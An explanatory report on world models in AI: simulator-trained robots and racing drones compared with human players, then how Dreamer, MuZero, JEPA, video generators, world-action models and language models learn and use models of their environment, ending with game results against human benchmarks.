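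A policy trained in a simulator inherits the simulator's mistakes. Ace's simulator overestimated air drag on very fast shots, and the engineers discovered this only when stronger opponents and harder smashes produced shots that fast. Dürr told Sony AI that the simulated ball dropped sooner than a real one. A smash that landed on the table in simulation could therefore fly too far in reality.

Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so a ball moving at 20 metres per second experiences about six times as much drag as one moving at 8. A small error in the drag formula can therefore go unnoticed in gentle rallies but make the predicted path of a smash badly wrong. More practice in the same simulator would not have revealed the problem, because the simulated smashes all followed the same faulty formula.

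Better cameras gave the engineers cleaner data, which improved the simulator's physics. That made the robot good enough to play faster rallies and collect data at higher speeds. In a later account, Sony AI describes updating all three of the simulator's ball models, which cover flight, contact with the table and contact with the racket. Each model combines physical equations with a learned correction.

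### Ace's results against people

| Date | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite players, two professionals | Beat three elite players, lost to both professionals |
| December 2025 | Two elite players, two professionals | Beat both elite players and one professional |
| February to April 2026 | Eight professionals | Won at least one match against seven |

The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained for about 20 hours a week on average, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). In April 2025 Ace also won one game against a professional but lost the match. The December results come from Sony AI (2026), and the 2026 results come from the company's later account.

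Ace's 2026 record is strong but uneven. Outside umpires officiated its matches against only four of the eight opponents. Of those four, Ace won every match against Miu Hirano, a former world number 5, and Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th at the time. It won half of its matches against Igarashi and a third against Ryuzaki. Ono, the only player it never beat, had the lowest career-best ranking of the eight.

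All eight were facing Ace for the first time, so they had little chance to find its weaknesses. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, whose serves and power might break through its defence.

### Racing drones

Engineers can surround a tennis table with cameras, but a racing drone has to carry its own, which was a serious handicap until recently. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presented Swift, an autonomous system that raced three human champions around a 75-metre indoor course. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone, and only two came from being slower.

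Swift combines both designs. A camera and motion sensors track its movement, but the position estimate drifts at high speed. Whenever a neural network detects a mapped gate, a Kalman filter uses the detection to estimate and remove the drift. The policy then converts the corrected state into thrust and turning commands. It trained on 100 million simulated steps in 50 minutes on a single workstation.

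That policy flew poorly outside the simulator at first, a problem engineers call the *reality gap*. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while an external system tracked it, measured the simulator's errors, added them to the simulation, and continued training. In more realistic simulations, three other methods that lacked this data failed to finish a lap. One of them, which used a model to follow a precomputed fastest route, had set the best lap time under ideal conditions. All three improved when the researchers gave them the same data on sensor errors, but only Swift finished reliably.

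A team at Delft University of Technology took another approach. They first trained networks to copy mathematically optimal flights, but the real drones crashed. They told the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) that the gap between the model and the real drone persisted however much they improved the model. So they switched to reinforcement learning and stopped trying to get the model exactly right. During training, they randomly varied the simulated drone's properties, many of them by 40 or 50% (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). A policy that can fly all of these simulated drones has a good chance of flying the real one, even if nobody knows its exact drag or motor response.

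In April 2025 their drone won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against human world champions. The organisers supplied the drone, which had one camera and no external tracking. Its official semi-final time was 16.59 seconds, while the best time by a human pilot in the knockout was 19.71 seconds. The official results list no time for its human opponent in any of its three races, probably because those pilots crashed or missed a gate. The results also list no time for the drone in the final, although a team member told ESA that it crossed the line first.

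The faster network was less reliable. It won the separate time trial for AI teams but completed five of its seven flights, while a slower network completed 88% of 43. Both of the faster network's crashes happened when violent turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit and the filter lost track of the drone. Bahnam and colleagues fixed this with a model of the drone that ran during flight. When an accelerometer reading differed too much from the model's prediction, the filter used the prediction instead. The drone then completed all three of its flights, compared with two of four without the fix. The sample is small, but this is a clear case of a model helping because the sensor had failed.

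A rival system in the same championship kept planning as a separate stage. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* reports that system's top speed in the time trial as 43.2 km/h, compared with about 100 km/h for the Delft drone. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the separate planning stage may not explain the gap.

### Where the model sits

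| System | Model used in training | Model used in play |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | Ball flight, bounces, racket contact and the arm | The arm's own motion |
| Swift | Drone, motors, battery and air, corrected with flight data | Drift in the position estimate |
| Delft's drone | A simpler drone with randomly varied properties | The drone's motion, used by the filter |

In all three systems, most of the detailed modelling happens before the contest. Sony AI's press release describes Ace's control as working "without reliance on pre-programmed models". That description fits how the policy learned but leaves out the simulator it learned in.

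Training compresses what is learned in the simulator into the policy. Swift's policy has only about 21,000 adjustable numbers, and most of them encode how to respond, with no explicit account of why. The drone can respond to a gate without imagining several routes through it, because its policy has already been adjusted over millions of attempts. An ambulance crew saves time in the same way when it decides in advance where to turn if the barriers come down.

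These systems trade flexibility for better reactions. Swift's policy was trained on one course, and nothing in its training prepared it to recover after a crash. Ace is a little more flexible because its inputs include a choice of target and spin, but it can't switch to a different sport.

### How much is speed and how much is anticipation?

Balls that clip the net test reaction most directly, because nobody can foresee the deflection. A ball moving at 8 metres per second takes 171 milliseconds to travel the 1.37 metres from the net to the end of the table. The young players' muscles took 181 milliseconds to become active. Ace has well over 100 milliseconds left even in its worst case, and Sony AI credits Ace's low latency for its quick responses to these balls.

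To test the effect of speed more directly, Sony's engineers replayed 139 serves and 484 strokes from the April 2025 matches to different versions of Ace's policy and simulated the robot's response. With fewer camera readings per second, Ace returned a steadily smaller share of balls. But doubling the number of decisions per second also lowered that share, probably because splitting a stroke into more steps makes it harder to learn.

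Some of its advantage also comes from measuring the ball's spin directly, which a human player has to infer. Without spin measurements, the policy's return rate fell sharply, though it still returned more than 65% of the shots, partly by working out spin from the ball's path. External cameras are common in robot table tennis. The humanoids that competed in Beijing in August 2026 had no onboard cameras and relied on ten cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

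Power contributed much less. Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, said the aim was a robot comparable in speed and reach to a skilled athlete (Euronews, *Meet Ace the AI robot can beat human table tennis pros*, 2026). In April 2025, Ace's fastest return left the racket at 16.4 metres per second, while its opponents' fastest left at 25.9. Ace also scored 16 points directly from serves against the elite players, who together scored eight, but a server doesn't have to react to a shot. The engineers had found Ace's serves in simulation beforehand.

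Some evidence suggests that preparation also mattered. In some games, Ace moved its arm between shots to a position from which it could reach quickly in many directions. It won five of the seven games in which it did this throughout, and two of the other 13. However, seven of those 13 were against professionals, so the comparison overstates the benefit of the routine.

As the training shots for the 2026 matches approached professional standard, Ace had less time to react, and the engineers added a reward for moving early to where it would hit the ball. In the same period they cut the time for detecting the ball by only about 1.5 milliseconds. Hirano said it felt as if Ace was "already waiting there" wherever she hit the ball. Sony AI also enlarged the networks, corrected the physics and fitted stronger motors, so we can't tell how much the new reward contributed to this.

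Swift's lead over human pilots also has more than one cause. Its latency was about 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it took off 120 milliseconds earlier on average. The earlier start accounts for at most about a quarter of its half-second lead. Swift also flew tighter turns. In the split-S, a half-loop down through two gates, the pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues hypothesise that training had optimised Swift's path over a longer horizon, while people plan only about one gate ahead. This fits the way such policies learn, because the training algorithm scores each action by the reward it leads to later.

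People can still look further ahead by taking their opponent into account. Human pilots slow down when they are ahead and take risks when they are behind. Swift ignored its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, even when it had a safe lead.

In January 2026, that difference helped decide the final in Abu Dhabi. TII Racing's autonomous drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, 12.032 seconds, according to DRONELIFE's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how its opponent, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim, often let it take an early lead and flew clean lines while waiting for it to crash. After eight races they had four wins each. In the ninth, Kim pushed hard from the start but stayed far enough back to avoid the turbulent air behind the autonomous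 drone. It then clipped a gate and could not recover, and Kim won the final.

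## How are world models built and used to choose actions?

Engineers mostly wrote the simulators for Ace and the racing drones by hand, but nobody can do that for a kitchen or a busy street, so a model of such a place has to come largely from recordings. A training algorithm adjusts a neural network bit by bit until its predictions match what happened next in the recordings.

Designers differ most over what the network should predict. Some have it predict the next video frame, others a description of the scene, and others only how well the agent will do. The choice affects what training data the model needs and how an agent can use the finished model to choose actions.

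### Practising inside a compressed world

The Dreamer agents make their predictions in a *latent state*, a compressed internal description of the situation. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents the third version, whose world model has six parts. Here $x_t$ is the image at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, $h_t$ a running memory and $z_t$ the description of the current image. Hats mark predictions.

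| Part | Rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Updates the memory |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | Describes the new image |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ | Predicts that description without the image |
| Reward predictor | $\hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Predicts the reward |
| Continue predictor | $\hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Predicts whether the task goes on |
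| Decoder | $\hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Redraws the image |

The encoder and the dynamics predictor produce the same kind of description, but only the encoder receives the new image. When a walking robot lifts a leg, the dynamics predictor has to work out from memory where the leg will be. Training brings the two descriptions together, so that the predictor can eventually stand in for the camera. The total error is

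$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ penalises mistakes in the redrawn image, the reward and the continue signal. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ pulls the dynamics predictor towards the encoder. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ pulls the encoder slightly towards the predictor, which favours descriptions that are easy to predict. The easiest description to predict would be the same one for every image. The decoder is there to prevent that, since it couldn't redraw different images from identical descriptions.

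The policy network, or *actor*, then practises in *imagined* rollouts, which are sequences of latent states. Each rollout starts from a situation the agent has encountered and lasts 16 steps. At each step, the actor picks an action and the world model predicts the next latent state and reward, without needing to generate images. A critic, like the one in Ace's training, estimates the rewards that would come after those steps. Without it, 16 steps would be much too short, because rewards much further ahead still matter. Dreamer discounts future rewards by 0.3% per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for $0.997^{1000} \approx 5\%$ of an immediate one.

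When Dreamer acts in the real environment, its actor turns the current latent state directly into an action without looking ahead, much as Swift's policy does. Dreamer learns its world model from images, actions and rewards that it collects as it goes along, so it has to practise in that environment. This is low-risk in a video game, but a half-trained robot can break things.

### Predicting only what affects the score

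A decoder also makes the network spend effort on details that change nothing, such as the pattern on a wall. DeepMind's MuZero has no decoder. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built its model from three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

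The function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state $s^0$. Given a hypothetical action $a^k$, the function $g$ returns a predicted reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state. From any hidden state, the function $f$ produces a policy $p^k$, which gives a probability for each action, and a value $v^k$, which is the total reward expected from then on.

For training, the algorithm takes a stretch of the agent's recorded play, feeds the real actions through $g$ for five steps, and adds up the errors in the predicted reward, value and policy. The true rewards come from the recording, and in a board game the true value is the final result. The target for the policy comes from the agent's search, which usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network gradually learns to choose those moves itself. Training does not require a hidden state to look like a chessboard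 or to contain enough information to draw one.

MuZero plans every move with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible futures one hypothetical action at a time. It grew the tree 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari games. Wherever the tree branches, the search follows the action with the highest score, which for small searches is almost exactly

$$Q(a) + 1.25\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

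$Q(a)$ is the average result of trying action $a$ so far, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries, and $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy network gave it at the start. Suppose a position has three possible moves and the search has made 16 tries:

| Move | $Q$ | $\pi$ | Tries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.50 + 0.250 = 0.750 |
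| B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 3 | 0.40 + 0.425 = 0.825 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475 |

MuZero tries B next, because three tries are too few to dismiss it. C ranks last even though its average result is better than B's, because the policy network gave it such a low probability. After the last try, MuZero normally plays the move it has tried most often.

This reliance on $\pi$ compensates for a weakness in the model. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three simple games and compared the rewards that their models predicted with the true ones. The predictions got worse the more a policy differed from the ones the agents had used to collect their data. The search still worked because $\pi$ steered it towards familiar actions, for which the model was more accurate. The researchers suspect that the model helps MuZero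 mostly by making its value and policy networks more powerful, and that planning with the model can bring only limited improvement. This is discouraging for anticipation, because an agent most needs a model's predictions when it considers unfamiliar actions.

MuZero aims for *value equivalence*, which means its model has to get the total reward right but may be wrong about everything else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a deliberate, task-relevant misspecification. An ambulance with such a model could treat a closed level crossing and a traffic jam as equivalent if each adds a minute, and it would still choose the best route. But the model is hard to reuse when the goal changes. If the next patient has a spinal injury and needs a smooth road, the model may lack information about potholes because its training didn't require it to track them.

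MuZero also modeled each action as having only one result. In 2022, researchers removed this limit by adding a learned chance event between the action and the next state, like a roll of the dice after a player's move.

### Predicting descriptions of the scene

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, predicts a description of a scene instead of its pixels, and needs neither rewards nor a decoder. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed the design in 2022 on the grounds that much of what a camera records is unpredictable and doesn't matter. When a ball is thrown past a tree, for example, a network can predict the ball's path but not the flutter of each leaf. A network that has to generate pixels incurs an error for every leaf it gets wrong, while a JEPA's description can leave the leaves out.

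Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one on more than a million hours of internet video. The training hides parts of a clip, and the network has to fill in descriptions of the hidden parts. The error is

$$\left\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\|_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with parts missing, $y$ is the complete clip, and $\Delta$ marks where the gaps are. The encoder $E$ describes what is visible and the predictor $P$ fills in the rest. The double bars add up the absolute differences.

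Because there is no decoder, the encoder could reduce this error to zero by giving every clip the same description, a failure called *collapse*. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by computing the target with $\bar E$, a slow-moving average of earlier versions of the encoder, and by preventing the training algorithm from adjusting the target to fit the prediction. This works, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that nobody fully understands why.

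Their own model handles collapse more openly. It learns from recordings of images and actions, and its training error has two terms:

$$\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + 0.1 \times \text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first is the ordinary prediction error. The second measures how far a whole batch of descriptions $Z$ is from a round, bell-shaped cloud, checking along 1,024 random directions. Identical descriptions would shrink the cloud to a point and incur a large penalty. Developers tune only one setting, the weight of 0.1, compared with six in the closest earlier method. *LeVJEPA* (2026) also aims to avoid such workarounds when training on large collections of video.

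Most JEPAs still predict a single future. If a car at a fork might go left or right, a network that minimises squared error will predict the average of the two descriptions, which may match neither. *VJEPA* (2026) instead predicts a probability distribution over future descriptions. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have so far studied this only in theory and in toy experiments. The survey also points out that people can't check any JEPA's prediction by looking at it. The prediction is a list of numbers, whereas a video generator's mistakes are often visible on screen.

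### From one camera frame to one movement

V-JEPA 2 cannot guide a robot on its own, because its predictions don't depend on what the robot does. So Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the recorded position of its gripper. The recordings included both failures and successes, and came without rewards or task descriptions. Training minimized the difference between the predicted description of the next frame and the encoder's description of it, plus the same difference after two steps in which the predictor had to work from its own output. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

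To make the arm reach for a cup, a person gives the system a photograph of the gripper at the cup as the goal. The system then chooses an action as follows.

1. **Observe.** An ordinary camera takes a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The robot also reports seven numbers for its gripper: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far it is open.
2. **Encode.** The encoder divides the picture into a 16-by-16 grid and describes each patch with 1,408 numbers. It does the same for the goal photograph.
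3. **Propose.** The planner draws a set of random movements, each shifting the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres.
4. **Predict.** For each movement, the predictor computes what the description of the scene would be afterwards.
5. **Compare.** The planner scores each movement by the distance between the predicted description and the goal's:

$$\left\| P(\hat a;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \right\|_1$$

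6. **Refine.** It keeps the best movements, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times. Engineers call this the *cross-entropy method*.
7. **Act.** The arm makes the movement at the centre of the final set. The camera then takes a new picture and the process starts again.

The latent state in this design has more numbers than the picture has colour values, 360,448 (16 × 16 × 1,408) compared with 196,608 (256 × 256 × 3), but it leaves out unpredictable detail. LeWorldModel uses a much smaller state, a single short vector per frame, and Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times as fast as a model built on a large pretrained encoder.

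Repeating the whole loop after every movement, which engineers call *model predictive control*, lets the robot manage with a rough model. In one test the gripper had to move 10 centimetres along one axis, but the best-scoring movement was in the right direction and only about 5 centimetres long. Because the robot looked again after each movement, it kept closing the gap, and in three such tests it finished within 4 centimetres of the goal.

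The method suits scenes that don't change while the system plans. The arm completed each movement before the system sent the next one, and the survey reports a planning time of about 16 seconds per action. The robot also relied on people to plan the stages of longer tasks. For picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, people chose three photographs to give it in order: the object in its grip, the object near its destination and the finished result. The robot spent 4 steps on the first, 10 on the second and 4 on the third.

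Comparing descriptions can also mislead, because two scenes may look alike but be many actions apart, as when a cup is just in front of a closed glass door in one and just behind it in the other. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the performance of such planners as promising but limited so far.

### Generating video that responds to actions

Video generators keep the pixels. Most begin with random noise and turn it into an image in small steps, and a common way of training them, *flow matching*, is simple enough to follow for one pixel. Let $x_1$ be the pixel's true brightness, $x_0$ a random number, and $\tau$ a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much of each goes into a mixture:

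$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1, \qquad \text{error} = \left( f(x_\tau, \tau) - (x_1 - x_0) \right)^2$$

If the true brightness is 0.8, the noise −0.2 and $\tau$ a quarter, the mixture is 0.05. The network $f$ should output 1.0, the full distance from noise to truth. Three quarters of that distance remains, and adding 0.75 to 0.05 gives the true brightness of 0.8. A trained network starts from pure noise and takes many small steps like this, for all pixels at once. Different noise leads to different images, so at a fork in the road the generator can show the car going left on one run and right on the next, instead of a blur of both.

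To respond to an agent, the generator also needs the agent's action as an input. It produces one frame, receives an action, and produces the next frame from that action and the earlier frames. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 does this 24 times a second and uses up to a minute of earlier frames, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds*. A ball rolls when the user bumps into it, even though no game engine is running, according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*.

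Almost no video on the internet comes with a record of the actions behind it. The original Genie, from 2024, worked around this by learning *latent actions*, each a small code for what changed between one frame and the next. A user can then pick a code to produce the corresponding change in the next frame. Zhu cautions that linking such codes to commands a robot can execute remains a separate problem.

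In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) found that a world model can learn the effects of actions from video even when only a small part of it is labelled with the actions taken. They trained Dreamer 4, a successor to Dreamer that predicts compressed frames using a variant of flow matching, on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. When they kept the mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of those hours, the model achieved 85% or 100% of the gain in image accuracy that it would have had from all the records, depending on the measure. They then supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape. In two very different-looking regions that the model had seen only in unlabelled video, it still achieved 76% and 80% of the gain. Such a model seems to learn most of what can happen from video alone, and to use the labels to learn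 which key makes it happen. It is much less certain that this would carry over from one game to a physical robot.

Dreamer 4 also shows how to get a policy out of a generator. Hafner and colleagues first trained the network to imitate the recorded players and predict rewards, then improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside generated rollouts, with no access to the game. Two precautions were necessary to make the generated outcomes depend on the agent's actions. First, the part that predicts the next frame receives the actions but not the task. Otherwise it might learn that agents told to find iron tend to find it, and show iron appearing whatever the agent did. Second, for a similar reason, the team trained this part on ordinary footage and left out the extra clips selected because the player succeeded. A further term in the training error keeps the policy close to human play.

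A system can also plan with the generator directly. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video model, to the same robot arm and used it to predict the results of candidate movements. They believed this was the first reported use of Cosmos to control a robot. Planning took about 4 minutes per action. Generators can also be used to test agents. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) describes how DeepMind placed its game-playing agent SIMA 2 in Genie 3 worlds it had never encountered, where it could find its way and follow instructions.

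*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the newest model in the Genie line in October 2026. The model has sound, more advanced physics, more natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini models. Paying subscribers gained access in November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). World Labs released its own model in September. *Atlas* (World Labs, 2026) describes a single network for text, images, video and 3D scenes that can continue a scene from one photograph along an exact camera path set by the user.

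A camera path changes what the viewer sees but not the world itself, so it is an action only in a limited sense. Genie 3 accepted slightly more, but Hafner and colleagues could not compare it with Dreamer 4 because it offered only camera movement and one general "interact" button. Systems that can generate almost any scene have tended to accept the fewest kinds of action, while those that accept detailed actions, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, work with only one robot arm or one game. An agent in the open world would need a model that handles both varied scenes and detailed actions.

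### Predicting video and actions together

A *world-action model* predicts what a robot will see and what it should do in one network. In Zhu's notation, with history $h_t$ and task $g$, it learns the joint probability of the next observation and the current action. That probability can be split in two ways:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g) = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g)\; p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}, g)$$

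The first version uses a policy to choose an action, then a world model to predict the result. The second predicts a future, then infers which action would produce it, a step called *inverse dynamics*.

Suppose a robot in a set of recordings grasps a mug by the handle 70% of the time and by the rim 30% of the time. The handle works in 90% of attempts and the rim in 50%. The probability of a successful handle grasp can be calculated in two orders. Starting with the action gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Starting with the outcome, a grasp succeeds with probability 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, and the fraction of successful grasps that are by the handle is 0.63 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.81. Multiplying the two gives 0.63 again. But a robot that first generates a successful future and then picks an action to match will choose the handle 81% of the time instead of 70%, so it will succeed more often than the robot in the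 recordings. Zhu warns that a network may generate a future that no action can bring about.

Developers have tried most of the possible ways to combine video and action generation. *OpenWAM* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing models that generate video and actions together, video first, actions first, or each separately. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes DreamZero, which adapts a pretrained video generator to produce video and actions together. LingBot-VA alternates between producing video and producing actions.

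Training a network to predict video as well as actions is attractive mainly because it gives the network more to learn from. A robot's action may be only seven numbers, while the next frame contains hundreds of thousands, so the network learns far more from each recorded moment if it has to predict the frame too. It can also learn from recordings of people. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) reviews systems such as GR-1, which first learned to predict video from cameras worn by people and then learned robot actions together with future images. Robot recordings are still needed at the end, because video of a human hand contains no motor commands. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) uses unlabelled video to train even the part of the network that will later produce the actions.

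Combining the two jobs has drawbacks. Generating good video takes a lot of computing, and *ZimaBlue* warns that doing it during control can make the robot update its movements less often. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) adds that the two aims may conflict, since what makes a picture convincing doesn't always help the robot grip precisely.

One response is to stop generating video once training is over. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video and actions together but generates only actions when in use. It performs about as well as systems that generate both. The world model may therefore be useful mostly for improving the policy during training. If so, this kind of robot is similar to Ace and Swift, in that the detailed prediction is done during training. It also means that many world-action models don't plan in the strict sense, because they generate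 one course of action without comparing it with others.

### What a language model knows about the world behind the words

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Zhu points out that the same training can produce a policy or a world model, depending on what the text contains. When the text is a log that alternates between an agent's observations and actions, a model that predicts the next action is a policy, and one that predicts the next observation is a world model. Researchers have used language models as world models for agents that operate websites. In systems such as WebDreamer, a language model describes what would happen after each possible click, and the agent uses these predictions to choose one.

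It is less clear whether a network that predicts sequences well has learned the rules of the world that produced them. The best-known evidence that it can comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. The researchers then trained small networks, called *probes*, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. For a model trained on randomly generated games, the best probes misread fewer than 2% of squares.

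A probe might pick up information that the model itself never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on some square. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could reach that board. This is strong evidence that the model tracked the board and used that information to predict moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that an even simpler probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by whether they are black or white.

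Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion by studying taxi journeys (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). They trained language models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, and the models almost always predicted a turn that was possible. The models did worse on a stricter test. Two routes that reach the same junction and have the same destination should allow exactly the same continuations, but the models' predictions often broke this rule. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others. Forcing a few detours made some of the models fail much more often, because they had no accurate map for finding another route.

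The two findings are compatible. Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to Othello, where a model trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did badly. Random play reaches many odd positions, so a model can predict it only by learning something close to the real rules. Good players and taxi drivers keep to a few sensible paths, so a model can predict their moves using shortcuts that work on those paths. A next-turn test also resembles the one-step goals of Richens and colleagues' myopic agents, whose success reveals little about what they have learned.

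In 2025 Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with planets. A network trained on simulated orbits predicted future positions well. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law that fitted them changed depending on which solar systems were sampled. Physicists use one law for planets, falling apples and spacecraft, and a network that hasn't learned it has less knowledge to apply to new cases.

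All these networks were small and learned from one kind of sequence, so the experiments can't establish how well the large language models of late 2026 represent the world. But they do show that accurate predictions on familiar cases are weak evidence of a correct underlying model. Checking for one requires testing unfamiliar cases, such as routes with a street closed.

### World models written as programs

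A language model can also write a world model as a program. In WorldCoder (Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, 2024), an agent explores a simple environment, and a language model writes Python code that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. For a puzzle about pushing crates, the code might move a pushed crate if the square beyond it is empty and otherwise leave it in place.

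The error here is the set of recorded steps that the program gets wrong. The language model revises the code until it reproduces every recorded step. WorldCoder adds a second condition, that the program must allow some way of reaching the goal. This makes the agent optimistic, so it tests the parts of the world it knows least about. If the supposed route fails, the language model uses the failure as new data and revises the program again. An ordinary planning algorithm runs the program to choose actions.

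A language model can build such a model from a handful of observations because it has already learned a great deal about crates and walls. People can read and correct the result, and a rule about empty squares works on a board of any size. In these respects it comes closer than most neural networks to the reusable model Craik had in mind. But somebody has to supply the state as a list of objects and positions, which a crate puzzle already provides and a street with a van, a cyclist and a child does not.

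## How have agents that use learned models done against people?

Researchers have tested agents with learned world models mostly in games, where scores make performance easy to measure. A good result can mean that the agent beat people, that the model helped it learn more efficiently, or that the model was accurate. Accounts of this research often treat these as one finding, but each can be true without the others. For example, an agent with no world model can beat people after enough practice, and an agent can play well with a model that predicts nothing correctly except the score.

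### MuZero in board games and Atari

MuZero learned Go, chess and shogi from the results of its own games and a list of the legal moves in the current position. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested it in matches against AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules and already played better than any person. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. No people took part, so the claim that MuZero beats people depends on AlphaZero's record. The new finding was that a model learned from play was as good for choosing moves as the exact rules.

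Longer searches suggest that MuZero's learned model of Go had no serious flaws. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move. Its play kept improving as the search time rose to 10 seconds, and it still matched a search that used the true rules. A search a hundred times longer considers many more positions, so a seriously flawed model should have done worse than the true rules.

In Atari games the researchers compared MuZero's scores with those of human games testers:

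$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{tester} - \text{random play}} \times 100\%$$

MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human benchmark is 100%. It trained on 20 billion frames of each game, which is more than ten years of non-stop play at 60 frames a second.

R2D2, the best earlier agent, had no world model and still reached a median of 1,921%, so beating the testers did not require one. But the model seemed to help MuZero learn from less play. R2D2 used 37.5 billion frames per game, nearly twice as many as MuZero. With only 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, a version of MuZero designed to need less data reached 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a model-free version of MuZero on one game, Ms. Pac-Man, with the same network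 size and amount of training. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

Searching for longer helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off, which the researchers attributed to a less accurate model. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy without looking ahead. In these games, the model seems to have helped mainly during training.

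The results also depend on which person the agent is compared with. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for both a human tester and the human record. This preprint introduced DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. Both agents below trained on 200 million frames per game.

| Game | Human tester | Human record | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
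|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30 | 864 | 799 | 384 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 290,090 | 51,310 | 24,079 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 101,800 | 100 | 26,432 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 1,219,200 | 0 | 1,852 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 114,000 | 0 | 0 |

Random play scores 2 in Breakout, so MuZero's 799 gives a relative score of 2,846% against the tester but only 92% against the record. In the last three games, players have to explore for a long time before they score much. Both agents did worse than the tester in those games, which a median over 57 games doesn't show.

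### Diamonds in Minecraft

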